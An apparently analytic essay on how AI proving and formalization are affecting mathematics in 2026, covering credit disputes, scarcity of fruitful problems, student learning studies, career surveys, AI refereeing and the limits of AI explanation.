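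Bessis was more pessimistic. He argued that Math, Inc. had taken the credit for the first formalization of a theorem of this calibre, and that there was "no social reward left for cleaning up after them". He quoted Patrick Massot, an expert in formalization, who predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Massot advised young people to work on less glamorous projects, which companies would be less likely to destroy.

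The code needed cleaning up. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), a conversation among Lean users, Chris Birkbeck of the project said that people had written all the key definitions. An AI tool he used counted 161 new definitions by Gauss. Most were very basic and had no supporting lemmas, and one was a less general version of a definition already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues found some proofs hundreds of lines long and others of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss had expanded the eight-dimensional project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A later pass cut this to 60,000, and they report that shortening the proof was harder than producing it. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, judged the code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

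In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said his small team could not improve Gauss and contribute to the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. The team then tested Gauss on the eight-dimensional proof and was surprised when it produced all of it. Poiroux said that in their excitement they had not fully considered the consequences. He said he understood why the silence looked deliberate, and promised to be more careful in future.

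The company and the volunteers agreed to announce the result jointly. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) credits the volunteers' blueprint and code, and accepts that the harder challenge is to organise and maintain formal proofs. It also gives the volunteers' estimate that the eight-dimensional case would have taken them another six months. But Hariharan told Scientific American, "It was our project". His team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of it.

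By April, Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, were bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards, and volunteers could join weekly sessions to help. The fear that nobody would revise the code had not come true, and Bessis's description of it as "orphaned" was at least premature. The team had started the project to understand the proof, and they still had that reason to continue after losing priority. But the project also had a Fields medallist, press coverage and a company that wanted the goodwill of Lean users. A group working on an obscure theorem might get neither a joint announcement nor help with the revision.

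People in the Lean community also wanted different things from formalization. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most Mathlib maintainers seemed horrified by the idea of letting AI write it, and asked what exactly the problem was. He needed many facts about elliptic curves to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress was slow. In September 2025, Math, Inc. had already overtaken another group's work on the prime number theorem. When somebody in Lean Zulip's *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025) asked Buzzard how he would feel if the company did the same to him, he replied that he would be "elated". Someone who needs a formal theorem as a tool benefits no matter who produces it, but someone who joined a project to learn or earn a degree may lose that opportunity if another group finishes first.

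### Why good problems can run short

Tao worries that mathematicians will run out of problems worth working on, even though anyone can write down infinitely many open questions. In September, Tao (2026) compared the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. For example, a very distant digit of π is unknown, but working it out would teach nobody anything. Most possible questions have no interesting connection to others, or are too easy or too hard for people to learn from the attempt. Tao thinks AI is now using up the fruitful questions in a non-renewable way.

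Mathematicians find fruitful problems partly by noticing what is difficult. If standard methods answer most questions in an area but fail on one, that question may need a new idea. AI removes this clue when it solves the difficult question as well as the ordinary ones, and Tao believes this has already happened in many areas. Problems that AI cannot solve could provide a new clue, but he sees no clear boundary between them and the problems it can solve. The models change too fast, and AI companies do not report the models' failures. A success rate, such as the 9 per cent in OpenAI's October release, does not help a student choose a problem. First Proof publishes failures, but its three rounds covered only 30 problems.

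Tao (2026) is more hopeful about the long run in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and the frontier will always expand because there is no limit to the number or difficulty of problems. There could still be a shortage of fruitful problems, since harder problems aren't necessarily more fruitful. But the expanding frontier suggests that the supply can recover, depending on what people learn from the solutions.

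### Whether solved problems replace themselves

Imagine a stock of 1,000 good open problems. People solve 50 a year, and each solution leads on average to one good new problem, so the stock stays the same size. Then AI starts to solve another 200 a year. If each AI solution immediately leads to r good new problems,

yearly change in the stock = 200 × (r − 1)

All these figures are invented, including those in the table, whose last row adds a delay before new problems appear.

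| New problems per AI solution | When they appear | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | At once | 550 | 100 |
| 1 | At once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | At once | 1,120 | 1,240 |
| 1.2 | Three years later | 400 | 520 |

Solving problems faster drains the stock faster if r is below 1 and makes it grow if r is above 1. Even when r is above 1, a delay before new problems appear can cause a long shortage. In the last row, each AI solution leads to more than one new problem, but the stock takes 18 years to return to 1,000. Some delay seems likely, because people often find new questions while they work to understand a solution, and solutions are already waiting to be studied.

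The usual reply to Tao is that solving problems has always led to new ones. Bessis agrees that this normally happens when humans solve them. Even someone who settles a conjecture by connecting two existing ideas usually introduces new concepts and open problems. Nobody has measured whether AI solutions also introduce them.

OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof is encouraging because it quickly led to new questions about better bounds and related functions. But Alpöge's proof soon settled the question about the bound. A new problem adds little to the stock of open problems if AI solves it before people have had time to learn from it.

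Plenty of good problems may not be enough to keep mathematicians in a field. By Thurston's account, the study of foliations still had many good problems when people left it. More open questions would not have helped mathematicians who expected him to answer them first.

### Why people may stop sharing ideas

Tao thinks the scarce resource is now a promising problem that someone has identified. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a large AI effort, as happened with Navier–Stokes, before the original project has reached its potential. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions to themselves, which Tao fears would reverse centuries of open science.

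In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Antonio Auffinger (2026) explains why secrecy may be new to many mathematicians. They have often shared the outline of a whole approach with visitors they had just met. He suspects they could safely do this because turning even a full outline into a proof took enormous effort. If a model can do that work easily, sharing the outline comes close to giving away the theorem. The sphere-packing blueprint was such an outline. The volunteers had made it public to attract help, and Gauss worked directly from it and their code.

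Colleagues had already told Auffinger that they would no longer post on arXiv, while trainees were posting rushed papers because they feared that others would carry out strategies from their earlier work. He had begun advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress. Colleagues learn less from work that is hidden or rushed. These are one mathematician's observations from a few tense weeks around the Navier–Stokes announcement, and nobody has measured how common such behaviour is.

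The problem predates AI. Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay by the Oxford mathematician András Juhász, points out that the history of mathematics is full of mathematicians scooping one another. Juhász says he has always thought twice before discussing his ideas, and adds that a colleague may forget a conversation and later "rediscover" its contents in good faith. If many mathematicians were already this cautious, AI can destroy less openness than Auffinger fears. But a colleague who took an idea still had to spend months proving the theorem, whereas an AI system may need only days.

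Biologists have faced a similar problem. Auffinger points to the Bermuda Principles, which asked scientists in the Human Genome Project to publish DNA sequences quickly. A later agreement tried to get credit for the people who produced them. Auffinger does not know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. It would probably be harder to design, because a promising direction may be only a casual remark rather than a definite piece of data like a DNA sequence.

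### The case against protecting problems

Some mathematicians have proposed reserving certain problems for people, and others want to ban AI from mathematical research. Juhász rejects both ideas. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refused because they valued the slow process of experiment. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them harms the public, and if they don't, mathematicians have to explain why anyone should pay for their work. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

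The comparison with cancer is fair when people need the result itself. Patients benefit from a cure even if nobody knows why it works, and an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still establish the theorems that assume it. The comparison is less convincing for problems valued mainly for the methods people invent to solve them. Such a problem can matter to the public even though its answer does not, so Juhász's two alternatives leave out an important case.

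He also assumes that people can learn from the solution. He writes that when a model produces a "checkable, human-readable proof", others can study and generalise its techniques. That describes the quasi-Riemann proof well, but not 17 million lines of Lean. And he expects solved problems to keep leading to new work, only faster. In the invented example, this means that r stays at 1 or above without a long delay.

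If he is right about that, there is no reason to reserve problems. Otherwise, reserving them would slow the loss but also deny people useful results. It would also be hard to enforce, since anyone with access to a model can try a problem in private. Explaining the solutions better would help more, because it would raise r without keeping anything from the public.

Even a readable proof would take the credit from people who had been working towards it. Thurston dealt with this by holding back some theorems about three-manifolds while he taught people the ideas behind them. This left fewer results on the public record for a time, but by his account more people came to understand the subject. When an AI company publishes a proof without its ideas, the record gains a result but fewer people come to understand the subject.

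## How new mathematicians are trained and kept

The people who could explain a machine's proof mostly learned mathematics by working on small problems. A supervisor might ask a new PhD student to extend a known theorem to a slightly more general case. The supervisor could probably do it in a week, and few people will cite the result, but the student spends months on it and can then try something harder. A student who gets the proof from a model in an hour learns little. Proving the theorem was a proxy for the student's progress, and it fails in the same way that a count of solved problems fails as a proxy for the progress of a whole field.

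### What a small problem is for

*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, by machine-learning theorists, argues that years of working through technical details teach PhD students to tell when an approach is promising, when a problem is leading them astray and which questions are worth asking. People also need these skills to use AI well, so students who skip this work may be unable to judge a model's output. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) tells his students at Purdue University that mathematical maturity comes from enduring confusion and pursuing dead ends, and requires them to disclose whether and how they use AI.

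Some young mathematicians describe this from their own experience. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes one whose first paper came from "simple but tedious" computations that an older student needed. AI would have done them easily, but the newcomer learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. Another now asks AI to explain difficult arguments step by step, and finds it harder each time to work through one alone. A third gets stuck less often thanks to AI, but has missed obvious observations because AI didn't suggest them.

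Such a measure can fail quickly, as it did in Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test for school students that could lead to a place on the country's Olympiad team. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026) reports that advancing required a perfect score for the first time in the test's history, and that the organisers discontinued the test over concerns about cheating. Bradford, a high-school student in New York, adds that results in supervised contests have hardly changed.

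### Experiments on learning with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave some high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

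Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults recruited online. In their first experiment, one group could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for three more. On those last three, the AI group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while a control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, whose weaker members could get answers from GPT-5.

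A second experiment screened people before they had any help. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole.

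Those effects appeared after a quarter of an hour, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require working with the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The odds of answering a word problem correctly in a later test, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25 per cent when the test was supervised and rose by 85 per cent when it wasn't. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have answered correctly, these changes mean that about 53 per cent would do so with supervision and 74 per cent without it. Judged by the unsupervised scores alone, students would have seemed to be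 learning more.

The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. But a change in the students or the curriculum would not easily move results on the two kinds of test in opposite directions.

The study closest to research training took place in a university course on discrete mathematics, where students learn to write proofs. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, gave 148 students access to an AI tutor at randomly assigned times. The tutor combined a chatbot instructed to withhold answers with a tool that commented on students' draft proofs. Early access improved homework performance (standardised effect 0.23) but made no detectable difference to exam performance.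 Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the last exam, even after adjusting for earlier scores, but this may be because struggling students turned to it more. Use of the draft-review tool showed no such link. Students could also use other AI tools for homework, which makes the comparison between the groups less clear.

AI can also improve learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students in subjects such as statistics and optimisation. The researchers invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and randomly chose which classes started first. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before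 they got an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked, but this requirement is consistent with the other findings.

These studies covered fractions, school mathematics and course material, where a teacher knows the answer and can check what students have learned in a supervised exam. None followed students through a PhD, where they work mostly unsupervised for years on questions whose answers the supervisor may not know. Based on this evidence, students who routinely ask AI for proofs will probably learn less from each problem. The studies don't show how much research ability they would lose, or whether they would gain other skills that matter more in future.

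### Who expects to stay

Even students who learn well may leave. Brandenberger and colleagues, three early-career mathematicians at MIT, ran an anonymous online survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026, starting nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. About 85 per cent came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a PhD. Most respondents were in the United States and worked in pure mathematics.

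The survey asked about career plans, uses of AI, motivation and the future of the field. For example, it asked how people would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and whether they would still want a career in mathematics if digestion became the main creative task. In the most striking result, 69.9 per cent of the 266 people who answered said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen "over the last couple of months". Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

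The 70 per cent includes people whose chance of staying fell only from 90 per cent to 85 as well as those who have decided to quit, so it doesn't show how many will leave. People shared the survey through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many saw it, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. The organisers call it an informal temperature check and warn against generalising from it. It also ran during a few unusually tense weeks, although nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release.

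The written answers explain some of the pessimism. One PhD student avoids AI to learn, but sees other students use it and publish more, which may help them get jobs. Another has less time to learn slowly because their adviser expects heavy use of AI. The machine-learning theorists suggest that junior researchers should write papers the old-fashioned way, with separate training in AI tools. A student who does this alone may have a harder time getting a job, so departments would probably have to agree on this approach. CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) brought 24 mathematicians to Harvard in September to draft recommendations that departments could discuss.

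### What teachers report

In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) describes a student who came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked to talk about it because "I really need some therapy". Another had lost the motivation to make any effort now that models could do everything from a prompt. Ranade teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, and she says many undergraduates in her lab now prefer to go straight into industry, whereas earlier ones would have applied for PhDs.

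Students also hear discouraging advice. Quanta Magazine reports that two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, told an audience of about 150 at Berkeley, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist". In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda, Alex Kontorovich says PhD students hear from all directions that "math is solved" and that they should leave. He disagrees and expects people to still be paid to do mathematics. In *What should we tell our students?* (2026), Lozano-Robledo reports receiving several messages from students unsure about a career in mathematics, and advises them to carry on.

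This testimony comes from teachers whom worried students sought out, so it can't show how common the worry is. Applications and enrolments over the next few years will be better evidence. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) gives some reasons for students to be less pessimistic. Universities will still need teachers, donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, and people with mathematics PhDs have historically done well outside academia.

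### Whether AI lets more people in

AI could also bring in people who never had much access to research. A student at a small university may have nobody to ask about an unfamiliar technique. One survey respondent now understands papers much faster because they no longer have to wait for an expert to answer most of their questions. The machine-learning theorists expect AI to help researchers who lack a diverse group of collaborators. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. If that holds for advanced mathematics, AI could make good tutoring available to far more people.

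The benefit depends on what newcomers use AI for. The people who submitted AI proofs they couldn't judge to the Erdős problems website had access to results, but lacked the training to help others absorb them. Cost may also limit access. Of the 181 survey respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves, and one feared that the job market would favour people who can afford the strongest models.

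### Sahai's case for more mathematicians

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) accepts that AI will outpace everyone but concludes that mathematics will need more people, unlike students who want to leave the field. He argues that people can understand difficult ideas only by struggling with them, but that they can share the struggle. He imagines many research groups that each spend a term or a year studying one set of ideas from an AI system, with AI's help. As these ideas accumulate, the world would need more groups.

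Sahai gives a practical reason for society to pay for this. Suppose an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles nobody had thought of. Even a proof that the plant is safe would apply only to a mathematical model of it, so people would have to judge whether the model matches reality. He wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people who could make that judgment. Leaving the decision to AI would mean accepting enormous risks for reasons that no human community understands.

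The obvious reply is that AI will also help people understand things faster, so fewer of them could do the work. Sahai answers that human biology limits how fast anyone can reach a deep understanding. That is true, but the number of people needed also depends on how far current practice is from the limit:

people needed = important ideas per year × years of work to understand each

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 200 important ideas a year and each takes five person-years to understand, so understanding them all requires 1,000 people. If AI quadruples the number of ideas and halves the work per idea, 2,000 people are needed. If it quadruples the ideas but cuts the work per idea to a fifth, 800 are enough. Sahai's conclusion therefore depends on AI increasing the number of ideas by a larger factor than it reduces the work of learning each one.

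A need for more mathematicians also does not guarantee that anyone will hire them. One survey respondent doubted that anybody would fund digestion on a large scale, and another did not expect to enjoy a job reduced to digestion. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that people cannot achieve any goal of mathematics without ample opportunity to study it. He criticises dividing funds according to who or what produces the most mathematical truth, since that would favour machines. Ranade doubts that society could train only the best. Finding the few great mathematicians means training tens of thousands of students, many of whom have chosen mathematics partly because it led to a steady job.

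### How a loss of people would build up

If fewer people train, fewer can work through the proofs that are already waiting. The effect would be slow at first. Imagine a field of 1,000 mathematicians in which 5 per cent leave each year and 50 newcomers replace them. If the number of newcomers falls to 35 a year, the number of mathematicians after t years is

N = 700 + 300 × 0.95ᵗ

| Years after the fall | Mathematicians | Extra work each must absorb to make up the loss |
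|---|---|---|
| 5 | 932 | 7% |
| 10 | 880 | 14% |
| 20 | 808 | 24% |

These figures are also invented, and the fall would begin only when the students missing today would have finished their PhDs. AI could offset a loss of this size if it made each person moderately faster at learning new mathematics. But if the newcomers have had less practice, each may learn less than the person they replace.

The loss could also lead to further losses. New students rely on earlier mathematicians to turn difficult proofs into lectures, textbooks and problems they can attempt. With fewer people to do this, a field becomes harder to enter, and more students may choose something else. Litt (2026) says in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding of mathematics could plausibly stall if universities do not adapt, even with AI far better than people at proving theorems, though he expects mathematicians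 to avoid this. Any recovery would be slow because mathematicians take years to train.

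## Whether AI can also do the explaining

The best reply to the worry about proof abundance is that mathematics could cope with fewer trained people if AI also checked, explained, refereed and organised the proofs it produces. If AI speeds up these later stages as much as it has sped up the search for proofs, the backlog clears and people have more to learn from than ever. AI made progress on these stages in 2026, but much more on checking than on the others.

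### Checking and repairing old proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's proof took 129 pages, and experts needed months to check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a simplified version of the proof over 11 days in August 2026. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

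The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so many agents can choose tasks at once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before work on its proof began, and caught several false ones this way. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

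Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that mathematically the result "tells us essentially nothing", since hardly any number theorist doubted Wiles's proof and the formal version follows the early literature. But he was excited because machines might soon check new research as people produce it, and expose papers that rely on unwritten facts supposedly "known to the experts".

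A machine check found more problems in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote that proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized all of it in 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but the formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places.

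The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies a technical family of groups and is a key step in the whole proof. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the assertion fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a repair that uses a theory Solomon published in 1976 and required a new theorem.

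Referees and readers had missed that gap for 40 years. The 34 departures amount to about one for every 440 pages. That rate is reassuring about the old literature, but it also shows what a line-by-line check can add. Both projects, however, started from texts that people had spent decades writing and explaining to each other. A new AI proof has no such history, so it still needs to be explained after it has been checked.

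### Explaining proofs to readers

Some AI proofs hardly need an explanation. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model did not use the usual probabilistic approach and produced a proof less than a page long. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Avigad mentions a solution from First Proof's first round that experts considered "completely correct and also quite beautiful". In the third round, though, referees gave a third of the winning system's solutions negative marks for exposition.

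*Explorable Proofs* (2026) comes closer than experts' praise does to showing whether readers learn more. It presents a tool that links a written proof to a formal version so that readers can explore the argument. In a usability study, people described proofs in their own words after reading them with the tool or with a baseline version. An instructor consistently ranked the descriptions of proofs read with the tool higher. A graduate student who assessed the descriptions in more detail found that these included more explicit steps and were more often fully correct.

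This is encouraging because the study measured what readers could produce, not only whether they liked the tool. The evidence is weakest on the quality that matters most here. Agreement was 0.56 for ratings of understanding and 0.44 for clarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A usability study also can't show whether specialists would learn a long research proof this way.

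François Charton of Axiom told Physics World that Lean could be a bridge in both directions, because AI can turn a formal proof back into lemmas and a sketch that a mathematician can follow. The Riemann proof is a hard test of this idea because Alpöge's version in ordinary language came to about 60,000 pages. Translating every line isn't enough. A useful explanation would omit almost all of those pages, and choosing what to omit requires knowing which steps matter most to the argument.

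Readers may also adapt. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematicians who know that AI proofs tend to start from basic facts can read them with that in mind. For now, people do much of the explaining. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a recent result in which AI did a large share of the discovery, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented it. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand.

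### Refereeing new papers

Buzzard expects formalization to make refereeing far less painful. If authors had to submit a Lean proof, referees could skip the line-by-line check and concentrate on whether the result is new, interesting and well explained. The cost may be manageable. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, but in a smaller experiment Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

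Papers without a formal proof need a different kind of referee. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that, in First Proof's first round, models sometimes cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Abouzaid found such errors hard to catch because no person who knew the vocabulary would make them. A human referee who relaxes when the author sounds competent will miss them. An AI referee that examines every line might catch them, and readers using AI found problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within about eight hours.

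One success does not show how often a model misses a serious error or objects to a sound paper, and editors would need to know both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious error, and that a model flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 sound papers. If experts check only the 180 flagged papers, they have 820 fewer to examine, and about 1 per cent of the papers the model passes are flawed, compared with 10 per cent of all submissions. If the model instead flags half of the sound papers, experts have to check 540 papers, which is only 460 fewer than without the model.

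Neither of the large formalizations provides these rates, because both tested the writing of formal proofs. Axiom plans to release its list of errors in the classification. Human referees missed all of them, so the list could be used to test AI referees.

Even with low error rates, AI would do only part of the job. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a report in which the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for judging how reliable AI results are and for developing mathematical understanding.

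### Turning first proofs into standard ones

Canonicalization means finding the best general form of a result, but the two big formalizations mostly contain narrower versions. The Fermat proof depends on several deep theorems, including ones by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, and the agents proved these only in the special cases the argument needed. That was efficient, but the next person who needs Mazur's theorem may need a different case. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard is still submitting basic definitions from number theory to Mathlib himself. He also still plans to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to do.

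The classification shows the difference between a first proof and a standard one even more clearly. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that a group of mathematicians was partway through rewriting the whole proof so that later generations could follow it. Axiom's agents worked from the older version. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) provides a map of the formal proof with links to its sources, so readers can at least find their way around. But the formal proof is 43.1 million lines long, or nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each original page.

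Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* is better evidence that AI can help at this stage. The Stacks Project is a free reference work on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, that Johan de Jong began in 2005. In November 2026 Axiom released a formal version of all of it in 16 million lines. Other people can import definitions from this single library, and permanent tags link each formal statement to the text that mathematicians already use. This could save people who formalize algebraic geometry years of work. However, de Jong and his contributors had already chosen the definitions, their generality and their order, so the AI only had to translate a standard account.

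The sphere-packing volunteers are a smaller example. Avigad writes that before Math, Inc. finished the proof without them, they had accepted AI-generated code and revised it to meet their standards, so people still had to make the code fit for others to use.

### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt thinks mathematicians would still have work to do even if AI eventually did every stage well. He imagined a library that superintelligent AI systems had filled with every possible proof, where mathematicians could read any proof but never write a new one. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work at once, because their job is to understand things. He told Howlett that his own job would not change at all.

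The library is more hopeful than Yehuda Rav's oracle, because it holds proofs and not only verdicts. It would contain the concepts that Rav feared losing, at least if some of the proofs use them. It would also contain endless proofs of facts like the value of a distant digit of π. Someone who reads one proof a week for 40 years would get through about 2,000, so choosing what to read would be a large part of the work.

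Litt's example suggests that many mathematicians would still want to understand mathematics even if they couldn't be first to prove something, and he is probably right. It doesn't show that anyone would pay them to do so. Unlike readers of unchecked AI proofs, the library's readers also don't have to worry that a proof is false. And the library could hold a volume of 17 million lines of Lean that nobody could practically read. It helps people only if it comes with good explanations and a good way to find them.

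### Avigad's case for optimism

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, doesn't assume that the library will ever exist. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he argues that mathematicians are wrong to think they are competing with AI, as drivers would be to think they are competing with their cars. He also thinks mathematicians identify AI too closely with language models that prove theorems. Other systems find patterns in mathematical data, search for unusual objects, or settle huge numbers of logical cases. He thinks these could change mathematics more because they offer new ways to explore it, but companies have spent far less on them.

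Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, accepts Tao's central point that when AI solves problems, understanding no longer comes with the solutions. One of his answers is to attempt harder problems. He credits Matthew Ballard with observing that AI has solved open problems by combining available techniques, helped by its knowledge of the whole literature and its ability to try countless variations. Harder problems might still require ideas that people have to supply.

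Another answer is to "think bigger thoughts". Bernhard Riemann had to give a lecture to qualify as a teacher, and in 1853 he offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics. Gauss reportedly picked the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that can curve in any number of dimensions, and Einstein later built general relativity on this geometry. Riemann could not have learned from any training reward that he was making good choices, because the benefits took decades to appear and were spread over many subjects.

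The answer about harder problems soon became less convincing. Avigad published it on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its 722 papers and six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody yet knows how much of the Riemann proof is new, so it may fit Ballard's description, but AI can evidently solve very hard problems. The answer about bigger thoughts is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI's limits. Even if a system proposed its own theories, people would still decide which ones they wanted to pursue.

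Avigad's optimism is also conditional. He warned in March that students can already use AI for the homework mathematicians have assigned for decades, and that engineering departments may stop needing mathematics courses. He found the survival of professional chess "small comfort", since schools don't require children to study chess for 13 years. He thinks mathematics will thrive if mathematicians take charge of the technology and scientists and engineers keep using mathematics to understand what they are doing. If scientists and engineers ask a chatbot instead, mathematics loses much of its support.

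### When clarity becomes a target

Suppose companies do start to reward AI systems for good explanations. They will need a measure, and the cheapest is to ask readers whether an explanation was clear. Readers can be wrong about this. A smooth text that makes every step look easy may leave them feeling that they understand an argument they couldn't reconstruct, and a system trained on their ratings would learn to produce that feeling. There are better measures, but they take longer:

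| What is measured | When the result is known | How it could improve without more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | At once | The prose hides the hard steps |
| Readers' own account of the proof | Within hours | The text supplies phrases to repeat |
| A new problem that readers solve unaided | Within days or weeks | Readers practise on very similar problems |
| Use of the idea in other work | After years | AI writes the later papers |

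The study of explorable proofs used the second of these measures, and the supervised exams in the experiments on learning used something like the third. Training requires judging huge numbers of attempts, so developers will be drawn to the ratings, or to a model that predicts them. Collas similarly argues that a system trained to recognise good mathematics optimizes a proxy that already exists, whereas mathematicians value an idea for what they can later build on it, which nobody knows when the idea is ranked.

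Ratings can still be useful. A proof that every reader finds baffling is probably badly explained, and training on ratings could correct many of the faults that referees found in First Proof. This training becomes risky once most explanations read well and the remaining differences in ratings depend more on style. Companies could reduce the risk by occasionally testing what readers can do on their own and checking that the ratings still agree with the results.

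### The time that reading takes

Since understanding is something people have, a machine cannot do all of the work of acquiring it. AI can find the right paper, fill in background and answer questions in seconds. The reader still has to think. Let s be the share of the time spent on a proof that AI cannot shorten, and let k be the factor by which it speeds up everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

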